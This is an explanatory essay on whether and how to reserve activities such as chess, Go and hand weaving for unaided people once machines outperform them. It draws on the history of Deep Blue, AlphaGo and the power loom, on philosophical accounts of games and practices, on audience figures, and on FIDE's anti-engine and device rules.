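# Reserving activities for unaided people after machines surpass human skill

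## What it means to reserve an activity for unaided people

A reserve is an activity, event, product or title that people keep, by rule, label, funding or law, for those who work without a specified kind of machine help. In competitive chess, the best-known case, programs have played better than any person for about twenty years, yet tournaments still match people against each other and punish players who consult a program. Hand weaving and other crafts have survived under different arrangements, some voluntary and some legally binding. "Unaided" means without the help that the particular rule forbids during the performance itself, so a grandmaster who studies with a program in the morning and plays from memory in the afternoon is unaided.

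For a long time, people rarely asked outside games, sports and crafts whether some work should stay with people after machines become better at it. By late 2026, AI systems have proved famous conjectures, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mathematicians and programmers now have to ask this question about their own work, as chess players did a generation ago.

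### How machines overtook people in chess, go and weaving

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played two matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He lost the first game in Philadelphia in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. In the New York rematch in May 1997, he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth, which gave Deep Blue the match 3.5–2.5. No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls, according to IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. The computer examined 200 million positions a second and evaluated them using rules its programmers had written with advice from grandmasters.

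People could still improve a chess computer's results for some years after that. Kasparov promoted Advanced Chess, in which a person and a computer played as a team, and such teams could beat a computer playing alone. Accounts differ on when this stopped. An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge dates it to 2020, but the writer Gwern, whom the essay follows, thought that by late 2015 the best teams were already mostly drawing against the best programs. Gwern calls the next stage "ultrahuman", meaning that the person's contribution no longer improves the machine's result and may spoil it. While the teams were still ahead, one could defend a human role in top-level chess because it improved the quality of play. People have kept playing chess even though that defence no longer holds.

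Machines took nearly two decades longer to surpass people at Go than at chess. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other. A player has about 250 possible moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess. *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, by the neuroscientist Christof Koch in Scientific American, puts the number of possible games at around 10^360, against 10^123 for chess. Good players rely on a sense of shape that nobody had managed to write down as rules. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, learned something similar from examples, using neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training. DeepMind trained one network to propose moves, using 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games, and then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to estimate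 the chance of winning from any position. AlphaGo combined the two by sampling promising lines of play and favouring the moves that most often led to a win.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the top three players in the world, looked at those games and predicted that he would beat the program 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. He lost to it 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Professionals have since changed their play by studying such programs, but they still play their tournaments against one another.

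Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who patented a power loom in the 1780s, argued that if a machine could play chess, a machine could surely weave. He had in mind a chess automaton then on show in London, which was a fraud with a man hidden inside. Cartwright spent about £30,000 and never made a profitable loom. The first profitable power loom, William Horrocks's of 1803, was slower than a person. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2016), it made about 35 picks a minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle across the loom. A good hand weaver made 100 picks a minute while the shuttle was moving, or about 65 after allowing for set-up and broken threads.

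The power loom succeeded because it was cheap to run. A factory could work it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers did. A second machine, which coated the lengthwise threads with flour before they went on the loom, let one weaver with an assistant run two looms. The loom became faster later, reaching about 100 effective picks a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. The number of hand-loom weavers in Britain peaked at close to a quarter of a million around 1810 to 1820. Their wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their numbers fell soon after.

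Allen also argues that the weavers' prosperity led to the development of the power loom. He calculates that at the cloth prices of 1800–14, which reflected high hand-weaving wages, a power loom with the flour-coating machine gave an acceptable return at 36 to 38 picks a minute. If weavers had earned only what a building labourer did, cloth would have sold for less, and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute just to break even. Developing it would have taken longer and cost more, and inventors might not have tried.

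The power loom did far more damage to weavers than Deep Blue and AlphaGo did to chess and Go champions, even though the loom beat the weavers on cost and the programs beat the champions at the game itself. People who buy plain calico want cloth, so mill cloth will do, but people who follow a world championship want to watch two people struggle with a hard game, and a program that plays better moves is no substitute. Koch made the same point in 2016 by noting that more people run marathons than ever, although cars and motorcycles are faster than any runner.

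### Engines and Elo ratings

An engine is a program that evaluates positions and picks moves in chess or go. A chess engine searches ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches by how good they are for each side. Deep Blue calculated these scores with hand-written rules, while Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers that regularly wins the engine championships, uses a neural network. Stockfish 18, released in early 2026, searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, but Stockfish's developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines. Deep Blue filled cabinets in a server room, whereas a player today can carry a much stronger engine into the tournament hall on a phone.

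Chess measures strength by the Elo rating, a number computed from a player's results and named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. It predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, works from printed tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* offers this formula as a close approximation to them:

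E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. If the player is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, ten to the power −1 is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 91 points and the weaker about 9. (FIDE's table has 0.92 for this gap, judging by the worked figures in ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*.) The formula doesn't determine how many of those points come from draws. Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten.

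After a game, a player's rating changes by a constant (10 for top players) times the difference between the actual and the expected score. The favourite in the example gains only 0.9 of a point by winning and drops 9.1 by losing, so a rating that is too high soon falls.

The best chess engines are rated far above the best human players. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). Stefan Pohl (2026), who runs long series of test games between engines, lists Stockfish 19, the latest release, at 3905, which is 1101 points above Carlsen. By the rating formula, Carlsen's expected score against it is about 0.0018 per game, or one draw in some 280 games with every other game lost.

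That subtraction is not strictly valid, because Elo ratings compare players within a pool who play each other, and engines on these lists play only other engines. Pohl chose the figure of 3905 as an anchor for the other engines in the test. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human numbers for engines no longer exist. An engine's rating also depends a good deal on the pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, which Graham Banks (2026) posted for a group of engine testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another.

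Even if Pohl's scale runs 300 points too high, the gap would still be about 800 points, and Carlsen's expected score would be about 0.01 per game, or one point from a hundred games. FIDE sets the stronger player's expected score at 100 percent for gaps above 735 points, as Chess.com explained in *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*.

Thinking time offers another way to compare engines with people, without a common scale. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play the human champion on level terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. Nobody tested this in a match, but the engine has improved a great deal since. The latest release alone gained up to 44 points in the tests that Stockfish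 reports.

### Four forms of reserve

In chess, the restriction is a contest rule. FIDE's laws forbid players to take help from an engine during a game, and anyone who enters a rated tournament accepts them. Engines have their own championships, and amateurs can analyse with a program at home. Because the rule restricts only people who chose to compete, there is little to object to in principle, and almost all the difficulty is in enforcing it.

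Hand-made goods need a label, because the buyer usually sees the scarf or the bowl but not how it was made. Manufacturers may still sell machine-made scarves as long as they don't call them hand-made, and customers who care about the difference can pay more for the hand-made ones. The higher price keeps the maker in business, but it also rewards anyone who can pass off factory goods as hand-made, much as the hand weavers' high earnings rewarded the inventors of the power loom.

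A label doesn't help a craft that no longer has customers, but governments and charities may give it public support. They list the craft on a register of heritage or endangered skills, and some also pay for training or support practitioners directly. Such lists often use the term "intangible cultural heritage", which means living practices and skills that communities pass on between generations, as opposed to objects and buildings. This form of reservation bans nothing, and taxpayers or donors pay for it. It preserves the knowledge of how to practise the craft, for which a few dozen competent people may be enough.

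The last form is a legal monopoly for hand producers. India reserves certain textile articles for handlooms by statute, so a power-loom owner who makes them breaks the law. This is the most coercive of the four forms, because it restrains manufacturers who never agreed to it and may raise prices for buyers who do not care how their cloth is made. It is also the only one that tries to protect a livelihood on the scale of the one Lancashire lost. A label or a training grant might have saved some fine weaving there, but it is hard to see how either could have kept a quarter of a million people at work on plain cotton.

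### Practices and decisions

In all four forms, the point is that a person does the activity. People who discuss what should stay human often mean instead that a person should hold the authority. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) addresses authority in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, where he separates questions of fact from questions of judgement. He would use an AI to read a cancer test if it were more accurate than a doctor. He would leave people to decide what a just outcome is, or what immigration policy a country should have, because the answer depends on which values they put first.

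Schneier uses chess as his analogy for factual tasks: people were best at first, then people with computers, and now computers alone. By that test chess should have passed to the machines, because which move is best is close to a pure question of fact, and engines are better than anyone at finding it. But people don't hold tournaments to find out which moves are best, so a test that may be sensible for decisions gives the wrong answer for a practice like chess.

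The two kinds of reservation also allow different amounts of help. A judge can let a program sort the evidence, and perhaps even suggest a sentence, and still hold the authority, as long as the judge actually decides and answers for the result. Schneier imagines machines applying rules that people have made and returning the hard cases to people. But a chess player who takes one move from an engine has broken the rule, even after thinking it over and freely choosing to play it.

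Some reasons for reserving an activity also hold up better than others as machines improve. In a comment on Schneier's essay, Keith Douglas asked what happens when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical or political matter, and recalled that people once thought grandmaster chess was beyond machines. Such a claim is a problem for anyone who reserves a decision because they think people make it better, since that may stop being true. It is less of a problem for those who rely on accountability or consent. Chess players accepted long ago that machines play better, and a stronger engine next year will not change their reasons for playing.

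A single event can involve both a practice and a decision. When a player is suspected of using an engine, the game is the practice and the verdict is the decision. A federation can consistently ban software during the game and use it to help reach the verdict, with people making the final ruling.

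## Deciding whether an activity is worth reserving

Before writing a rule, the people in charge of an activity have to work out whether they and their public value the result or the fact that a person produced it. One way to find out is to imagine a machine version that nobody can tell from the human one, and then consider how people would react if they were told which was which. Buyers of plain calico would not mind, but followers of a chess championship would feel cheated, even though the moves were the same. The answer can also depend on the purpose, since someone buying a scarf for work may want only warmth, but the same buyer may care a good deal about who wove it when choosing one as a wedding present.

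If an activity is valuable only for its result, reserving it for unaided people makes people worse off, unless the reserve serves some other purpose. Philosophers have given several accounts of why doing an activity can be valuable in itself, and all of them fit chess fairly well. They fit less well with crafts that people practise for a living, which make up most of the cases that guilds and ministries have to decide.

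### Games and unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes the book's main definitions. According to Suits, people doing ordinary work look for the most efficient available means to a goal, while game players deliberately use less efficient ones. The goal can be described without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line 42 kilometres away. The rules forbid efficient ways of reaching it, such as riding a motorcycle, and players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible.

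On this account the ban on engines is an ordinary rule of chess. The game already forbids moving twice in a row, a very efficient way to trap the king, and the ban rules out another. Suits also explains why a cheat can't get what an honest player gets. A card player who cheats may take the pot but has replaced the goal of winning with the goal of getting money, because a player can win only by following the rules.

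A weaver who sells scarves does not fit the definition well. When a good hand weaver could still outpace a power loom, weaving by hand was efficient. Hand weavers today use the slower method, but often because customers pay more for hand-woven cloth, which is a reason the definition excludes. The hand loom is the right tool for someone who wants that higher price.

Suits has a partial answer. He places a player's reasons for playing, such as wealth or glory, outside the game, so a professional who enters a tournament for the prize still plays chess. One could similarly argue that only a weaver who keeps the rule can make a hand-woven scarf, whatever the weaver wants the money for. But a falsely labelled scarf keeps the buyer just as warm, whereas nobody has won a chess game if the apparent winner used an engine. A weaver who breaks the rule still cheats the buyer of something, though the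 buyer may never notice.

The Grasshopper later goes much further, claiming that carpenters, politicians and even thieves are playing games while believing they are going about their business. If that were true, the definition couldn't help anyone choose what to reserve. The narrower version gives a usable test, which is whether practitioners would keep using the slower method if they were no longer paid for it. Amateur chess players would, since nobody pays them now. A weaver who has to pay rent may not be able to, and then a rule about looms won't keep the craft going unless somebody also buys the cloth or subsidises it.

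### Goods that only the activity can give

In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but badly wants candy. The adult offers 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually find reasons to play in chess itself: a particular analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. Cheating would then deprive the child of what they play for.

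Chess offers what MacIntyre calls internal goods, such as analytical skill, which people can get only by playing chess or a game very like it. External goods, such as candy, money and prestige, can always be had in some other way. A better machine leaves the internal goods intact, since no engine can exercise a player's analytical skill for them. A reserve with large prizes or a large price premium needs strict enforcement, because the money attracts people who have no other reason to take part and tempts the others to cheat.

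The Go champion Lee Sedol's retirement doesn't fit this account easily. Lee gave up professional play in November 2019, at 36, more than three years after losing to AlphaGo. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* quotes his explanation to the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Few people were better placed to appreciate the internal goods of Go, and AlphaGo had not taken away his ability to play.

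Lee may have lost more than an external good, the prestige of being the strongest player in the world. MacIntyre includes the attempt to excel among the child's new reasons. When a program plays far better than any person, a player who takes excellence to mean the best Go that anyone or anything can play loses something inside the practice, and much more than a player who takes it to mean the best Go that a person can play. A federation can ban programs from its tournaments, but it can't make its champions measure excellence only against other people.

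Lee has stayed interested in the programs. Kim reported in *Can't stop AI in Go* that, at an AI company's event in March 2026, Lee recalled losing to one even when he started with a handicap of two extra stones on the board. He barely won a game when the program had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time. He also suggested that AI teaching could make Go easier to take up.

Crafts raise a different difficulty, because their internal goods are harder to separate from income. MacIntyre's other example is portrait painting. The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) explains that he counts both excellent portraits and "the good of a certain kind of life", the life of a painter, among its internal goods. The painter's fees are an external good, but few people can live as painters without them. A machine that deprives painters only of their fees may therefore end that way of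 life too, much as the power loom ended one in Lancashire without stopping anyone from weaving at home for pleasure.

MacIntyre also holds that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods. Sponsors, taxpayers and most buyers of hand-made goods lack that experience, so they have to rely on practitioners to tell them what is worth protecting, and practitioners have an obvious interest in the answer.

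### Chosen difficulty when work is over

Suits and MacIntyre wrote when machines did much less. John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that a future without work could be a good one, and he makes his case for games and crafts in a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*. He argues roughly that dedicating oneself to a skilled performance is a good way to live, but that economic pressure distorts it because makers have to compromise on skill to sell their work. He concludes that the craft life goes best within a life of games, which is free of that pressure.

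Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that success in it serves no larger purpose. A trivial game can still produce real skills and friendships. The condition rules out the Grasshopper's claim about carpenters, since even a person with a pointless job needs the wages. Danaher observes that nobody needs a blacksmith to forge a sword or a carpenter to make a table by hand any more. He thinks only the income keeps such crafts from being games.

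For a weaver who now earns a living by weaving, that exception is the main consideration. Danaher imagines that crafts no longer provide an income because everyone already has enough to live on. A weaver who lost that income tomorrow, with nothing to replace it, would probably spend the day at another job. His argument also has a gap that a basic income wouldn't fill. He shows that pay can spoil a craft, but his conclusion requires crafts to do better without pay, and some skills take years of full-time practice that somebody has to fund. Chess might not have players of Carlsen's strength if nobody could earn a living at it.

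Danaher does accept a limit that helps decide what not to reserve. If self-driving cars prove safer, he argues, a person who insists on driving puts others at risk and ought to stop, and the same reasoning may apply in many other fields. Unlike a weak move in chess, which hurts only the player who makes it, a surgeon's mistake harms the patient, so the surgeon's satisfaction in operating can't justify reserving surgery for unaided people. Someone might still defend reserving it on other grounds, such as preserving the skill in case the machines fail.

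In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a more extreme future, in which human effort serves no practical purpose at all. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review explains that this goes beyond unemployment, because machines could also condition people's bodies while they slept and put knowledge into their brains without study. One of Bostrom's remedies is "artificial purpose", a difficult task that people take on although nothing requires it. Climbing Everest is such a task. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that a helicopter could already take people to the top, and that everyone would regard this as cheating. This kind of cheating is easier to detect than cheating at chess, because a helicopter is much harder to hide than a phone.

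Another of Bostrom's examples, described in The Independent, is a gift someone makes by hand to express a feeling for the recipient. A machine can't replace the maker, because the recipient cares who made the gift. But the example depends on the two people knowing each other, and most craft goods pass between strangers. Hand workers also haven't all chosen difficulty the way a climber has. A weaver may use a hand loom because weaving is the only trade available, and outsiders' enjoyment of the idea of hand weaving isn't a good enough reason to keep the weaver at the loom.

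Hammerton also raises an objection from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. If spectators want to watch people play chess, which is an empirical question, today's players don't need that reply, because they supply something that no engine can.

### Who watches and plays chess

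Chess.com, one of the main online platforms, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million members in November 2026, according to *Chess is booming* (David Averre, 2026). Those totals exaggerate the growth, since people abandon accounts or open several, so the number of games is a better guide. Members played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. In the spring of 2020, they played a little over 9 million a day, according to Front Office Sports' *Check, Mate*. Play therefore more than tripled while membership rose eightfold. As another check, the data company Stream Hatchet reports that 10 million members were active on 20 January 2023, then the busiest day in the site's history.

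Viewership of the top events has not followed the same trend. The sixth game of the 2021 world championship match peaked at 613,376 simultaneous viewers (ChessTech's *Most watched top game*, 2021), and the 2023 match peaked at about 572,000 (Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024*, 2024). The 2024 Candidates tournament, which selects the champion's challenger, reached 215,000, with 3.9 million hours watched in total (Stream Hatchet's *Chess Streaming Proves Its Staying Power with the Candidates Tournament 2024*). Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion who is now FIDE's deputy president, told Averre that most of the newer fans only play a couple of games a day on their phones, and that many have never been inside a chess club.

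Engine tournaments also have an audience, though a much smaller one. About 229,000 users followed the opening stage of the tenth season of TCEC, the main engine championship, over 24 days in 2017. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* presents this as an 83 percent rise on the previous season and as proof that engine chess rivals the top invitational events for people. But the total for all 24 days is less than two-fifths of the number watching Carlsen at a single moment in 2021. The pandemic chess boom came between the two counts, so the true ratio is uncertain. Few people watch computers play each other, but the blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* goes too far in claiming that nobody does.

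Chess draws its largest crowds for reasons other than the quality of the moves. Chess on the streaming site Twitch peaked at 370,000 viewers during PogChamps 3, a tournament for popular streamers, according to Inven Global's *Chess viewership bigger than Overwatch on Twitch*. The peak for the Candidates, where some of the world's best players competed, was well below that. In March 2021 the Indonesian master Irene Sukandar played Dadang Subur, an online player, in a match meant to expose him as a cheat. ChessTech puts the audience at 1.25 million, about twice the world championship's peak later that year. Many of those viewers seem to have cared whether Subur had chosen his own moves.

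Tom Stafford argues in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that spectators value the effort players put into their skill and want to see the best human win. The figures are consistent with this, but PogChamps suggests that many viewers will watch anyone they already like.

### Go in Japan, Korea and China

Go has been shrinking in Japan. The country had 1.2 million players in 2023, according to a leisure survey reproduced in the forum thread *Go World News*, while shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, held steady at 4.6 million. Prize money has also fallen. In 2023 the organisers of the Honinbo, a historic Japanese title, cut the winner's prize by 70 percent and reduced the tournament to a 16-player knockout with a five-game final (Elom, 2023, *Honinbo Squeezed*). Japan's seventh-highest earner in 2024, Yamashita Keigo, made 13.4 million yen, or about 90,000 dollars, according to *Japanese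 pro earnings 2024*.

The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional Go body, is in financial trouble. It stopped updating one of its news sites after March 2025 because it had too few subscribers. Its reform committee warned in an interim report, *日本棋院経営改革委員会中間報告概要* (2025), that continuing deficits would reduce its net assets to 500 million yen or less and make it hard to maintain a safe level of working funds. The committee's tasks include finding ways to increase the number of Go players in the age of AI.

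Shin Jin-seo, Korea's best Go player, passed 10 billion won in career prize money in February 2026 and took the Korean record in November with 11.05 billion, according to Edaily's *26세 신진서, 바둑 통산 상금 1위 등극...누적 110억5000만원 돌파* (2026). So sponsors were still paying for human Go ten years after AlphaGo. But one champion's winnings are a poor guide to what an average professional earns, and they don't show whether fewer children are learning the game.

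Charts of international tournaments in the *Go World News* thread show Chinese professionals becoming more numerous after a period of Korean dominance. The charts measure competitive strength, which can grow while sponsorship or amateur play declines.

### What accounts for the difference

Superhuman programs arrived in both games, so their arrival alone can't explain why chess boomed and Japanese Go shrank. The surge in online chess came 23 years after Deep Blue's victory. A contributor to *Japan's dire straits* (2022) recalls that a cash crisis forced the Nihon Ki-in to reorganise in 2003. That was 13 years before AlphaGo played Lee. Shogi programs have also overtaken the professionals, but shogi kept its players between 2022 and 2023.

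Averre credits the chess boom to the pandemic, smartphones and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy that reached number one in 63 countries. The boom began before Netflix released the series in October 2020. By May of that year, according to Front Office Sports, Twitch viewers were already watching more than 8 million hours of chess a month, and the game's popularity there had grown sixfold since March. Streamers such as the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had an audience ready when people were stuck at home. Go players had phones and lockdowns too, so the streamers' personalities and the luck of a hit series probably mattered a good deal.

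Engines may have helped by making chess easier to follow. A broadcast can show a bar that moves when a player blunders, so a beginner knows something has gone wrong before the player does. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess* compares the effect to Greek tragedy, where the audience knows what the hero doesn't. According to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026), FIDE's coverage of the 2026 title match added an AI move predictor and estimates of each player's winning chances.

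But Korean Go broadcasts also use AI commentary, and viewers respond to it. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) compared live chat around moments when the AI featured prominently with chat from matched quiet periods. Viewers took up the AI's judgement in 20.4 percent of messages around the prominent moments and 5.8 percent in the quiet periods. Most of these viewers deferred to the program, and a few disputed its reading. The sample was only 619 messages, and a single person classified them. Since Go viewers have the same aid, it is unlikely to be what sets chess apart.

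Engines have also done some harm. According to a March 2026 Bloomberg report discussed in *Dream machine* (2026), preparation with engines has led to a glut of draws at the very top of chess, and grandmasters now play less predictable moves to win. A tournament that bans engines during play can therefore still lose some of its interest because players studied with them at home.

### What a human label is worth

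A guild can't infer from the large audience for human chess what buyers would pay for a human-made object when a machine makes one just like it. There is evidence that the label itself matters. *Dream machine* cites a December 2025 report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that audiences engaged far less with work labelled as AI-made than with work labelled as human-made when everything else was held constant.

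Engagement is weaker evidence of what people will pay, because it is free to the viewer. Someone who scrolls past a picture marked as AI-made may still refuse to pay a pound more for a human one. *Dream machine* also estimates that AI tracks get a fraction of a percent of listening on a music streaming platform, despite their huge number. Most new songs by unknown people get few listeners too, so a preference for human musicians explains only part of that gap, if any.

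A guild can collect better evidence from its own sales. It could sell hand-made and machine-made versions side by side, honestly labelled and otherwise as alike as possible, then change the price difference from week to week and count how many of each people buy. If sales of the hand-made version collapse at a premium too small to cover the extra labour, a label won't support the makers, even if customers praise handwork in surveys.

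### Questions to ask before reserving an activity

- If a machine produced the same result and everybody knew it, what exactly would players, spectators or buyers lose?
- Would practitioners keep to the slower method if it stopped paying? If not, who will pay them, and for how long?
- Who suffers when a person does the job worse than a machine would? If it is a patient or a passenger, the pleasure of doing it is not a good enough reason.
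- Do the practitioners want the reserve themselves, and are they content to be the best among people?
- Were the numbers of players, apprentices or customers already falling before the machines came? A ban on machines won't cure a decline that has another cause.
- What premium have customers actually paid for the human version?
- How much could someone gain by cheating, and would anyone notice?

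## Writing the rule and keeping machine help out

A federation that wants unaided play has to define aid, and its wording affects what it can enforce. The key sentence in FIDE's *Article 11*, the part of the Laws of Chess on players' conduct, forbids players "during play" to use "any notes, sources of information or advice", or to analyse a game on another board. It doesn't mention engines, but a player who consults one breaks the rule, as does a player who uses a move whispered by a grandmaster friend or a crib sheet in their own handwriting. An annex to FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) lists books, notes, coaches and spectators as examples of forbidden sources.

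FIDE bans all outside information, which suits a contest between two minds. A ban on "chess engines" alone would lead to disputes over whether it covered databases of old games, or a chatbot that passes on an engine's analysis. FIDE's wording would not work for a weavers' guild, because weavers copy patterns from books and take advice from each other. A craft rule therefore has to name the machines it excludes, or the steps that a person must do by hand.

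The words "during play" allow players to prepare with an engine, as they can in Go. Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) describes training with AI as commonplace and its use in competition as strictly forbidden. Strong programs are free and nobody could police what players do at home, so this is probably the only restriction a federation could enforce. Players may therefore spend part of an "unaided" game repeating moves they memorized from an engine.

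The rule also has to cover people other than the players, because someone else may supply the moves. FIDE's fair-play commission has jurisdiction over trainers, team captains, relatives, journalists, spectators and the arbiters who supervise games. A ban from chess is a much weaker threat to a relative with no interest in the game than to a trainer.

### Whether carrying a phone is an offence

Article 11 of FIDE's rules forbids any electronic device in the playing venue that the arbiter has not specifically approved, and the venue includes the toilets and the refreshment area. A player who evidently has one on their person loses the game, whether or not they have looked at it. An event's rules may set a milder penalty. They may also let players keep a device in a bag, provided the device is completely switched off and neither player uses the bag without permission.

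The case for punishing possession is that use is hard to prove. A player needs only a moment alone with a phone to cheat, and afterwards there may be no evidence of what was on the screen. But players can also lose a game because they forgot a phone in a coat pocket.

FIDE has also changed how it describes the devices it bans. The notice to arbiters *Changes of the article 11.3.b.of the Laws of Chess* gives the wording adopted in 2014, which covered mobile phones, electronic means of communication and "any device capable of suggesting chess moves". The current version bans all electronic devices and lets the arbiter make exceptions. This wording is better suited to changing technology because nobody has to show that a particular watch or pair of glasses can suggest a move.

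The Fair Play Regulations, which FIDE has applied since 18 November 2024, distinguish cheating from "other" violations. Cheating by outside help means deliberately using a device or another source during a game. "Other" violations include refusing a search and bringing a phone or other forbidden items, such as smart glasses, pens or wallets, into the hall. A careless player can therefore lose a game without FIDE calling them a cheat. Attempts count as cheating, so a player caught setting up a device can't use the defence that they hadn't yet received a move.

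The Laws let an event allow a phone in a bag, but the Regulations list bringing a phone into the hall as a violation and don't mention that exception. An organiser should settle the matter in the event's own rules. The Vegas Chess Festival's *Electronic Devices Policy* is a good model. It requires the device to be fully off, not just silent or in airplane mode, and in a bag that stays at the table until the game ends. A player who has a device on their person faces a penalty even if it is off.

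FIDE was still applying the 2024 Regulations in late 2026. The rules FIDE (2026) approved in August for the world championship match in Geneva refer to them directly, and the decisions FIDE (2026) has listed since then, up to 24 November, include no change to them. Changes may be coming, however. FIDE records that its Council set up a working group on sanctions for fair-play breaches in March 2025 and sent a draft of new Laws of Chess to another group in August 2026. Anyone copying the wording should check for a newer version first.

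### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

The International Correspondence Chess Federation, which runs the world championship in chess by post and server, made the opposite choice and lets all its players use engines. They have days to think about each move, and a game can last more than a year. No arbiter could watch them for that long, so a ban would mainly have handicapped the players who obeyed it.

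Players in recent correspondence chess world championship finals have drawn the great majority of their games. Each side can spend days checking every move with a program far stronger than any human champion, so players rarely make a losing mistake, and one or two wins can decide the title.

The draws don't by themselves show that the people no longer contribute anything, because two equally skilful players with equally good engines would also draw. A better test would match correspondence masters and their engines against the same engines running unattended for the same number of days. If the masters scored no better than even, it would be hard to argue that they add anything to the engines' play.

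The draws are better evidence of what happens to a contest when its organisers drop the ban. Correspondence players still have work to do, such as choosing which lines the engine should examine and for how long, and some of them evidently enjoy it. But this work is closer to research than to chess played across a board. If a federation permits machines only because it can't keep them out, its members will probably end up doing something different, possibly with far fewer decisive results.

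Some chess sites have an intermediate rule that lets players in slow games consult opening books and databases but not engines. This allows the sort of help that correspondence players used before computers, but players may have three days, unsupervised, to make each move.

### Chess960 and memorised preparation

Organisers can also leave preparation unrestricted but make it less useful. Former world champion Bobby Fischer devised Chess960 in the 1990s to put creativity ahead of preparation, according to Hindustan Times' *Shuffle the back rank, keep the score* (2026). The pawns start in their usual places, but the organisers shuffle the pieces behind them shortly before the game, and Black's arrangement mirrors White's.

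The name Chess960 comes from the number of possible starting positions. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 placements. The queen can go on any of the six squares left, and the knights on any two of the remaining five, which gives ten pairs. The king must stand between the rooks, so they can fill the last three squares in only one way, and the total is 16 × 6 × 10 = 960. An engine can analyse all of these positions in a night or a month, but a player who has memorised twenty moves of analysis from the usual position would have to do the same for 959 others.

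Shuffling the starting position in Chess960 does not stop players from using an engine during the game, since engines also play these positions very well. It may increase the advantage of cheating, because honest opponents have no prepared openings to rely on. Chess960 therefore needs the same searches as ordinary chess.

FIDE has started to treat Chess960 as a serious competition. FIDE (2025) approved regulations for an eight-player world championship in Weissenhaus, Germany, under the name Freestyle Chess. Magnus Carlsen won it in February 2026, ahead of Fabiano Caruana, according to the Chess Federation of Armenia's *GM Magnus Carlsen became World Champion* (2026). ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) reports that delegates meeting in Samarkand in September approved plans for a dedicated Chess960 rating. FIDE's own list of the assembly's decisions does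 not include this, so the rating is best described as planned for now.

A separate Chess960 rating would be useful for more than pairing players and choosing who qualifies. An ordinary rating partly reflects how well someone has memorised openings, and a Chess960 rating should reflect that much less. If the two ratings ranked players in nearly the same order, it would mean that memorised preparation matters less to who is best than many players believe.

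### Aids that some people need

Some people can't take part without an aid that the rule, read literally, would forbid. The US Supreme Court decided such a case in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin, a professional golfer, had a circulatory disorder in his right leg that made walking a course painful and dangerous. The PGA Tour required players in its main events to walk and refused to let him use a golf cart. Martin sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires reasonable changes for disabled people unless a change would fundamentally alter the activity.

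The Court ruled for Martin by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a change could be fundamental in two ways. It might alter an aspect of the game so essential that the change would be unacceptable even if every competitor got it. A smaller change might also be fundamental if it gave the disabled player an advantage over the others, and not merely access to the event.

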